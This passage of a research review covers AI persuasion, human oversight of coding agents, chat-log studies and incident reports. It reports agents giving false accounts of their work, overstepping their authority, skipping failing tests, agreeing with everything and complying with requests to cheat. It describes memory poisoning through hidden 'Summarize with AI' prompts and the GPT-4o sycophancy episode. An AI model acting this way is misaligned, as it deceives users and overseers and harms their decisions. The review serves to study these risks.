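In all these experiments, researchers introduced the bias on purpose. In ordinary use, some of the same biases could arise without anyone intending them.

| Influence | Would someone have to intend it? | What users could see | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased autocomplete | No, a model can pick up a political bias in training | The suggestions, but mostly not the bias | Shortly after writing |
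| Political chatbot | Usually, to make it campaign for one side | The arguments, but not which claims were false | Up to 10 months later |
| Agent with a hidden goal | Yes, in the form tested | Few signs, especially in emotional situations | End of the conversation |
| Chatbot selling books | Yes | Little, even with labels | After the researchers revealed the sponsors |
| Sycophantic advice | No, training on users' ratings can produce it | The agreement, which they tended to like | End of the conversation |

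Only the political studies in the table followed people for long. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the 2026 experiments again after five to ten months, the effect of the AI conversations had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

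A single conversation therefore has only a small effect after most of a year. The remaining effect is evidence that people had not just told the researchers what they wanted to hear. A fading effect can still matter if the conversation is the day before an election or leads straight to a purchase. The effect may also fade less if people encounter the same bias every day, as they might with autocomplete, but nobody has measured whether repeated small shifts add up.

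### Influence outside the laboratory

Influence this large can also do good. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which AI talked people out of conspiracy beliefs, and others in which it talked people into them. In the financial scenarios used by Sabour and colleagues, the helpful agent led people to switch to the best option in 32% of cases, compared with about 5% for the manipulative agents.

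The experiments also had unusually attentive participants. Most people do not spend nine minutes debating housing policy with a chatbot without being paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues regard this as a major limit on political persuasion by AI. This limit matters less for shopping, writing and personal advice, because people start those conversations themselves. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products.

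Outside the laboratory, people can also consult other sources. Salvi and colleagues asked their participants not to look up the books elsewhere, which made the experiment better controlled but removed this ordinary defence. If rival campaigns used equally persuasive chatbots, their effects might largely cancel out, but none of these experiments had two assistants argue opposite sides to the same person. Competition would also do little to correct a bias that the leading models share. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had access to the same AI, its developer could favour one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for.

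## Studies of people supervising AI agents

Someone who hands a task to an agent has to judge work they did not do and may not have watched. Most research on how well people do this is about programming, because programmers were the first to use agents widely and researchers can run the finished code to see whether it works.

### Errors that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a silent defect, a mistake that the study's automatic tests did not catch. In the remaining two, it had a mistake that made the tests fail, and a comment explained what was wrong. Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the tests covered only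 basic functions.

In one task, the code had to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the total was not zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with results (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. On average, they were only about 0.2 points more confident when they had fixed the defect, so their confidence was almost useless as a sign of whether the code worked.

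Few of them had accepted the code without looking, as the table shows.

| How far participants got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Made a check aimed at the task's own requirements | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the other two defects without such a targeted check. The largest loss came from general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. Most participants did scrutinise the work but looked in the wrong place, so "cognitive surrender" describes their behaviour poorly. In five tasks, participants produced the evidence they needed but did not see what it meant.

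Participants who were more skilled in Python, the language used in the tasks, fixed more of their silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience delegating work to agents made no detectable difference. These results fit Bainbridge's view that supervisors need the skills of the job they supervise, and suggest that practice in using agents does not replace those skills.

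The share of defects that people fixed varied from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so 39% is not a general measure of how well people supervise agents. One participant found the tasks low-stakes and said they would check more if the work were serious. The study also had no group that reviewed a human colleague's code, and people might miss just as many of a colleague's mistakes.

### Attention after a visible failure

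Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled an AI citing an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". The experiment tested whether a visible failure has this effect and how long the effect lasts.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when they did one task with correct code in between. A gap this large would arise by chance about 5 times in 100. The researchers suggest that a failure makes people more careful for a short time and that a single success is enough to end that effect.

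The 11 results came from only six people, and the explanation does not fit the numbers very well. Participants who had not yet reached the visible failure in a round fixed 39% of silent defects. If the extra care had worn off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. Part of the drop is therefore probably due to chance.

Participants also saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the other three. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often, but recognised more of the defects. One participant was surprised to fail a task and began to suspect traps in the rest. Everyone received this feedback, so practice with the tasks might explain the improvement instead. But feedback also helped students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

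### Approvals in everyday work

Company records can show how people supervise agents over hundreds of sessions. When the AI company Anthropic first studied how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 previous sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 did so in over 40%.

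Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users no longer approve every step, but instead watch the work and step in when something needs correcting.

The same figures are compatible with users taking less care. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she has turned on automatic approval, she can object while the agent works only by interrupting it, so she may interrupt more often even if she watches less. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, people interrupted to give missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and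 because they had already had enough help in 7%.

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more intervention. People who use an agent 750 times within a few months are enthusiasts who may have worked differently from the start. Choosing between the two readings would require knowing how many of the agent's mistakes each group let through, and the published figures do not include this.

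Newer figures suggest that approving every step was never very useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so a careful person would approve nearly all of them too. But users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they think harder about a plan than about one command in a long series.

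Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous would have run. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans.

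The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was defending a change to its product. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that people tire of confirming actions but wants more independent evidence of how safe the checker is. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that the checker still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

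*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides evidence from outside the company. It followed 400 people over time as they repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents, covering 11,429 reviews. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Their approval rate for changes written by people fell over the same period, so they had not become more lenient in general. But all four agents in the data were updated during 2025, and if their code improved, that could explain the additional approvals and the drop in comments.

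### Failures that users report

A programmer who reviews code sees only the finished product, but users also care about how an agent behaves while it works. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for complaints about this behavior in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026. They left out cases in which the agent wasn't capable of the task. With the help of a language model, they sorted 6,623 reported failures into 23 categories in seven groups.

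| Kind of failure | Share of reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting resources, running on or stopping too early | 29.0% | The agent tried to stop itself 294 times |
| Departing from instructions or a plan | 26.8% | The user approved a plan and the agent did something else |
| Giving a false account | 17.3% | The agent reported a file as updated when it was not |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | The agent rewrote text when the user wanted only advice |
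| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | The agent agreed with all feedback |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | The agent revealed customers' names and reservations |
| Meeting the target but not the purpose | 1.9% | The agent skipped failing tests so that they would not count |

These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. The forums attract programmers, people post about what annoys them, and failures that nobody noticed are missing. Over the period, the share of complaints about instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about time and resources grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents got better at following instructions and people gave them larger tasks. However, when one share falls, the combined share of the others must rise, even if those failures become no more common.

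The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to rate five of the categories each. The failures that people considered most serious tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice, such as an agent bypassing security controls. These ratings are opinions, and only 14 to 17 people rated each category, but they agree with the results of the silent-defect experiment. Users who had experienced a kind of failure thought it was easier to notice than did users who only found it plausible. This is only weakly reassuring, because people can report only the failures they noticed.

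People also don't reliably recall agents' failures without prompting. When asked at the start to describe a time when an agent had let them down, only about half gave a specific example. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. Survey questions about whether people's agents have ever failed them will therefore miss many failures unless they include examples.

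*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied 20 students who were new to delegating tasks to agents. According to Mittal and colleagues' summary, users often regretted delegating when the agent exceeded the authority they had meant to give it, even if they rated the output a success. If Marta checks only her new internet contract, she won't find out that her agent also sent her bank statements to three providers.

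### Dishonest instructions

An agent may also do exactly what its user wants when the user wants something dishonest. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a game. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others told a simple program how to report them.

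| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A person who cheats by writing rules has to state the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six whenever the die shows a two, while someone who turns a dial towards profit does not. The researchers argue that vague instructions make dishonesty easier because they let people avoid feeling or looking like cheats. When they repeated the study and let participants choose whether to delegate, they found nearly the same rates.

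The researchers' measure of honesty somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The dial had seven settings, and only the setting for greatest accuracy counted as honest, so anyone who set it one notch away counted as a partial cheater. But the main results held when the researchers instead measured how far the reports exceeded the true rolls.

The results look less alarming when people instruct agents in ordinary language, as most do today. In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an AI agent and for a human agent. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with written rules. They did not ask the AI agent to cheat more than they asked the human agent to.

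The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. In the die game and a similar game about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. AI models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by now, and newer ones may refuse more often. Participants could also gain only small sums.

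An employee who refuses to lie protects other people from a dishonest employer. A compliant agent removes that protection, and closer supervision by the person who ordered the lie will not restore it. Users may also approve a lie they didn't ask for. If Marta tells her agent to get as much compensation as possible for a slow internet connection, she may approve a complaint that describes outages she never had.

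### Studies that vary the agent's autonomy

To learn how greater autonomy affects supervision, researchers need to compare people whose agents have different amounts of it. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Code with Me or for Me?*, a study of 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions. Each student did one task with Copilot and another of the same type with OpenHands, an agent that can edit files and run code on its own.

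The students solved 25% of the tasks with Copilot and 60% with the agent. On the tasks they solved, they spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent. The agent's working time brought the total to 27.9 minutes, so the work took about as long but left the student free for about half that time. However, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, a preference that would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. One student said Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand the changes. Shen and Tamkin likewise thought that programmers learned by fixing errors.

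More autonomy therefore brought better results with less effort, but perhaps also less understanding. The two products differ in other ways, though, and none of the students had used a coding agent before. Chen and colleagues also planted no errors, so the experiment cannot show whether students became worse at catching them. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) varied autonomy itself, but measured privacy concerns, trust and willingness to use the agent.

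Longer studies tend to rely on self-reports. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, six months apart. Both times, 84% said that AI had made them more productive, while the share who said that some part of their working experience had got worse rose from 14% to 27%. Neither figure measures how many errors they caught. Direct observation is usually brief. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) is based partly on 40 minutes of observed work per person and calls for longer studies.

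A programmer supervising an agent has to judge both the code it writes and the actions it proposes, such as deleting a file. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether people who review the code carefully look as closely at the actions. Dissanayake and colleagues tested people on code, whereas Anthropic's testers faced a dangerous action, so the two groups' very different success rates are not comparable.

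None of these studies varies an agent's autonomy and then follows its users for months. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) compared four arrangements for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills: people could correct the agent's plan, check each action, do both or do neither. It used simulated services and an older model, GPT-3.5. A longer version could randomly assign people to these arrangements, plant an error every few weeks and occasionally ask everyone to do a task alone. Mitchell and colleagues would expect people to catch fewer errors over time. If Anthropic is right about its experienced users, those with the most autonomous agents would check less often but still catch the errors that matter.

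## Evidence from real conversations, clinics and surveys

Chat logs, medical records and surveys show how people use AI when no researcher has chosen the task or decided when the AI will be wrong. This evidence sometimes covers very large numbers of people, but it is weaker than experiments for establishing causes.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions in chat logs

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for disempowerment potential, meaning the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic, which develops Claude, illustrates all three with a user who asks whether their partner is manipulative. If Claude simply agrees, the user may form a false picture of the relationship. If it tells the user to put self-protection ahead of communication,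 it may displace the user's own values. If it drafts a confrontational message and the user sends it unchanged, the user may regret it.

The researchers had AI models read the conversations, partly to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. It also wrote summaries of common patterns, which the researchers could study without reading the conversations themselves.

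| Potential to distort | Moderate | Severe | Moderate cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI supports a questionable belief | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

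Severe cases are rare, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have a severe potential to distort beliefs.

These rates depend on how accurately Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so this is a lenient standard. Severe cases are also so rare that if the model wrongly graded just one harmless conversation in 2,600 as severe for beliefs, half of the severe cases in that category would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found some clear mistakes. For example, when they searched for users who treated Claude as a master, the model also flagged users who made Claude call *them* "Master".

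In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude more often agreed too readily with what the user already suspected than invented facts, which it seldom did. These suspicions were commonly about what another person was thinking. In the other two categories, Claude typically judged someone's character, for instance by calling a partner "toxic", or wrote complete messages for the user to send. Users usually asked for these judgments and messages, and few objected to them.

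The riskiest subject was relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% of conversations had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion (Anthropic's chart shows about 9.5%). The rate was roughly 5% for health and wellness, and also for society and culture. It was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. The overall rates therefore depend heavily on what people use Claude for, and they could be much higher for a chatbot used mainly for companionship.

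Sharma and colleagues also graded four "amplifying factors", which are not harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely. In about 1 conversation in 300, the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Severe emotional attachment to the AI appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and extreme deference to its authority in 1 in 3,900. The more severe any of these factors was, the more often the conversation also had disempowerment potential. Some of this link may come from the grading, since the same model graded both the factors and the disempowerment potential from the same text. For example, a user who writes "you know better than me" is deferring to the AI's authority and may also seem to be handing over her moral judgment.

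### From potential harm to actual harm

A severe grade means that a conversation could easily have misled someone, not that it did. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a patient who depends on a doctor for both treatment and information. The doctor could abuse that position, but a good one doesn't. A user may also disbelieve Claude or talk to a friend before acting. Someone who is sure that strangers are following him may have believed it for years, and researchers can't tell from the conversation whether Claude strengthened the belief.

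Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs of actual effects, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted values. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted and later wrote "it wasn't me". Most users who adopted conspiracy theories expressed no regret and kept believing them. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

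The study's definition of disempowerment leaves out most losses of skill. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS does not count as disempowered, because she can still see the world accurately and act on her values. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well people perform unaided.

### Ratings and changes over time

When users give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down, they also share its text with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 of these conversations. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having adopted values or taken actions that weren't their own. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave better ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

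Training on users' ratings could make such conversations more common, as it could with the sycophantic replies that Cheng and colleagues studied. Sharma and colleagues tested this risk with a preference model, a program that developers use in training to predict which answers people will like. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated several answers to each, and let the preference model choose. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked without it. The preference model did not clearly favor disempowering answers, though users' ratings had suggested it might, but it didn't discourage them either.

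Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase took several months, so the new models probably don't explain all of it. A shift towards personal subjects cannot explain all of it either, because the share also rose within the riskiest subjects. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. Claude may also have made fewer basic mistakes and so drawn fewer complaints about them, which would make personal conversations a larger part of what people rated.

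Anthropic was studying its own product. Two of the four researchers worked there, and its models graded the conversations, which are private, so outsiders cannot check the grades. When it announced the results, the company said it believes the vast majority of AI use is beneficial, which the study did not measure. But it also published results that could embarrass it, including the rise over time. The researchers released their grading instructions so other developers could run the same analysis on their own chatbots.

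### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI might weaken professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had almost 28 years' experience on average and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

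The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. This let the researchers compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. A gap this large would arise by chance about 9 times in 1,000.

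The mix of patients had changed too. More of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger as a group, and younger people tend to have fewer. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and for 37% of patients the records did not give the reason for the examination.

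Workload changed as well. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that doctors may have been more rushed or tired. But the count excludes screening examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the count did. Patients from the waiting lists might also have been less likely to have adenomas.

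Part of the drop could be regression to the mean. A doctor who has an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three, even if her skill hasn't changed. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops. By a rough calculation, two-thirds of the overall drop came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Nobody has a good explanation of why AI would affect women's skills more.

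The results with AI are also puzzling, because on days with AI the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Perhaps the doctors had lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case the detection rate without AI would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the average number found per examination hardly changed.

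Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". A doctor who expects the AI to point out growths may focus less on spotting them and more on making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. They argue that this is safe as long as hospitals make sure their doctors can still work without AI. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials to determine whether the effect is real.

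### Later studies in Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 millimetres across.

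| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was removed, neither they nor the experienced doctors did reliably better or worse than at the start, after adjusting for differences between patients. The data make a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely among the experienced doctors.

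The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss could disappear when doctors go back to working without AI. The Norwegian study was also less likely to find a loss. AI had not improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it. The count excluded the smallest growths, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors also had about two years to improve through ordinary practice, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

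A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years, with AI used in some examinations but not others. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others' rates did not change significantly. This is encouraging because these doctors, like those in Poland, were using AI throughout the study. But a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. The study did not randomize patients, so another possible explanation is that those examined without AI were more seriously ill.

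*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) classes the Polish result as a "signal", its label for findings from a single study or from a design with plausible rival explanations. The Norwegian and Japanese results are another reason for caution. A randomized trial could provide stronger evidence by assigning some doctors to alternate between days with and without AI, and others to work entirely without it over the same months.

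### Surveys of workers and students

Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information. According to Riva and colleagues' summary, workers with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The first result could mean that trust makes people careless, or that people trust AI most on the tasks it does well, which need less checking.

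*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey of 299 STEM students at five North American universities. The students rated their agreement with statements about their coursework and their use of AI. The researchers measured three habits: reflection (monitoring one's own understanding), the need to understand why something works, and critical thinking.

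Students who used AI more scored lower on reflection, critical thinking and the need to understand. For each standard deviation more AI use, the researchers' model predicted scores lower by 0.66, 0.41 and 0.21 standard deviations, respectively. Students who trusted AI more also used it more. Students with more experience of AI were no less prone to this pattern, and those who liked technology, took risks and felt confident with computers were more prone to it.

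In the survey of 666 people mentioned at the start (Gerlich, 2025), frequent users of AI scored lower on critical thinking. Riva and colleagues add that cognitive offloading statistically accounted for this link: frequent users handed over more mental work, and people who did so had lower scores. The journal has since corrected Gerlich's article, so exact figures are best taken from the corrected version.

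All three surveys also fit the reverse explanation, that people who dislike effortful thinking use AI more often. Suppose that AI has no effect on how anyone thinks, and that 50 of 100 students dislike effortful thinking. Suppose 40 of those 50 use AI heavily, compared with 15 of the other 50. Then 40 of the 55 heavy users (73%) dislike effortful thinking, compared with 10 of the 45 light users (22%), so a survey would find that heavy users think less.

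In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who enjoyed effortful thinking opened the chatbot less often, which makes this explanation more plausible. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that their results are associations and cannot establish causes, but their statistical model assumes that trust leads to use and that use weakens engagement. They took this sequence from theory, and adding an intermediate step such as offloading does not help to confirm it, because people who dislike effort would also offload more.

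Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a cycle in which AI use weakens students' habits and weaker habits lead to more AI use. To test this, researchers could survey the same students at the start and end of a year. If AI use weakens habits, then among students who started with similar habits, those who used AI more should have weaker habits at the end. A better test would give some students, chosen at random, a reason to use AI less.

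The student survey also relied entirely on what students said about themselves. A student who copies a chatbot's explanation and feels she has understood it may report plenty of reflection, while a more self-critical student may notice her shortcuts and report less. Choudhuri and colleagues used established questionnaires and found no sign that asking everything in one survey had distorted the results. But they didn't give students a problem to solve alone, so the lower scores don't show that heavy users had become less able.

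### Agreement with the experiments

The evidence from experiments and logs is most consistent on flattery. The experiments show that flattering replies can change people's views, and the logs show that people receive such replies in ordinary life. Neither shows how often these replies lead to lasting harm.

The surveys' findings on trust agree with Shaw and Nave's experiments, in which people who trusted AI more followed more of its mistakes. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers did not assign people's level of trust in any of these studies.

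The trials in classrooms and online left open whether people who lose their AI have lost an ability or only try less hard. The colonoscopy results bear on this question. If doctors did worse on alternate days without AI but showed no lasting loss after giving it up, that would suggest a change in attention or habit. But the evidence for the drop and the evidence for no lasting loss come from different countries, doctors and measures, and AI may not have caused the drop. The AI in these clinics also only marked spots on a screen and did not explain anything or write a diagnosis, so the results may not apply to chatbots.

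Researchers could learn more by combining chat logs with surveys. Anthropic suggests interviewing users, following them over several conversations and running randomized trials. With users' consent, researchers could compare the effect a conversation seemed likely to have with what the person believed and did a month later. They could also count the people an AI had helped to correct a mistake or make a better decision, which none of these studies did. Personal agents such as Muse and Dots would need a separate study, because Sharma and colleagues collected their data nine months before those agents came out, and a log of an agent's actions may contain few of the user's own words.

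## Reported cases of exploitation, deliberate and accidental

Sometimes the first sign of a problem is an incident report published by a security team, a watchdog or the developer. These reports describe real products in ordinary use, which most experiments do not.

An assistant's users can be exploited by someone or something that takes advantage of their trust. Exploitation is deliberate when a person sets out to do it, and malicious when that person also means harm or does not care about it. It is inadvertent when a system misuses people's trust without anyone intending it to. The harm to the user may be the same either way, but people who exploit deliberately will look for a way around any fix.

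### Planted memories

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking such a button opens the visitor's own AI assistant and asks it to summarise the page, and also to remember the company as a trustworthy source or to recommend it first. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

This kind of manipulation works because many assistants now keep notes between conversations, such as a user's preferred style or current projects, and use them to answer later questions. Suppose that in March Marta clicks a summary button on a blog about internet tariffs. The summary is accurate, but the click also adds a note to her saved preferences that the blog is an authority. When she asks in June which provider to switch to, the assistant may not be able to tell that she never wrote the note, so it may favour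 whatever the blog recommends, and she has no reason to connect the advice with the button. A misleading web page might have affected one answer, but the note can affect every later answer on the subject until she deletes it.

Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and counted over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. All came from real businesses, not criminals. Several concerned health or finance, and one came from a company that sells security products. The most aggressive put whole passages of advertising copy into the assistant's memory. Free tools make such buttons easy to add, and their makers market them as a way to get AI systems to cite a website more often. A recipe site that does this to get more citations is deceiving its visitors on purpose, though "malicious" seems too strong a word for it.

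These figures count attempts, and Microsoft does not say how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the instruction, or whether anyone's later recommendations changed. It adds that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The report's most alarming examples, such as a business that fails after a poisoned assistant recommends cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. In the bookshop experiment described earlier, the share of people who chose sponsored books more than doubled when the assistant had instructions to sell. But those instructions were much more forceful than a stored note that calls a company trustworthy, so such a note could have a far smaller effect.

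The count of attempts is probably too low, because the email sample would miss any button whose link nobody had emailed.

Microsoft says that its Copilot assistant now blocks known kinds of planted instruction, lets people see and delete what it has stored, and separates users' instructions from outside material. That separation is probably harder here than with an email or a web page, because the planted text arrives where the user's request would normally be.

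### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people were using in ChatGPT, accidentally made it flatter users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT had become excessively agreeable and even supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

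OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During one stage of training, the model writes answers, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.

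A thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, so it is often a useful signal, but how heavily it is weighted matters. Suppose Marta writes that her provider has cheated her, and the model produces one frank reply and one flattering one. The numbers below are invented.

| Reply | Main signal | Users' ratings | Score if ratings count for 10% | Score if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
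| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

With these numbers, training favours the flattering reply once users' ratings make up more than a third of the score. The frank reply still scores higher on the main signal, but the flattering reply's higher user ratings outweigh that lead.

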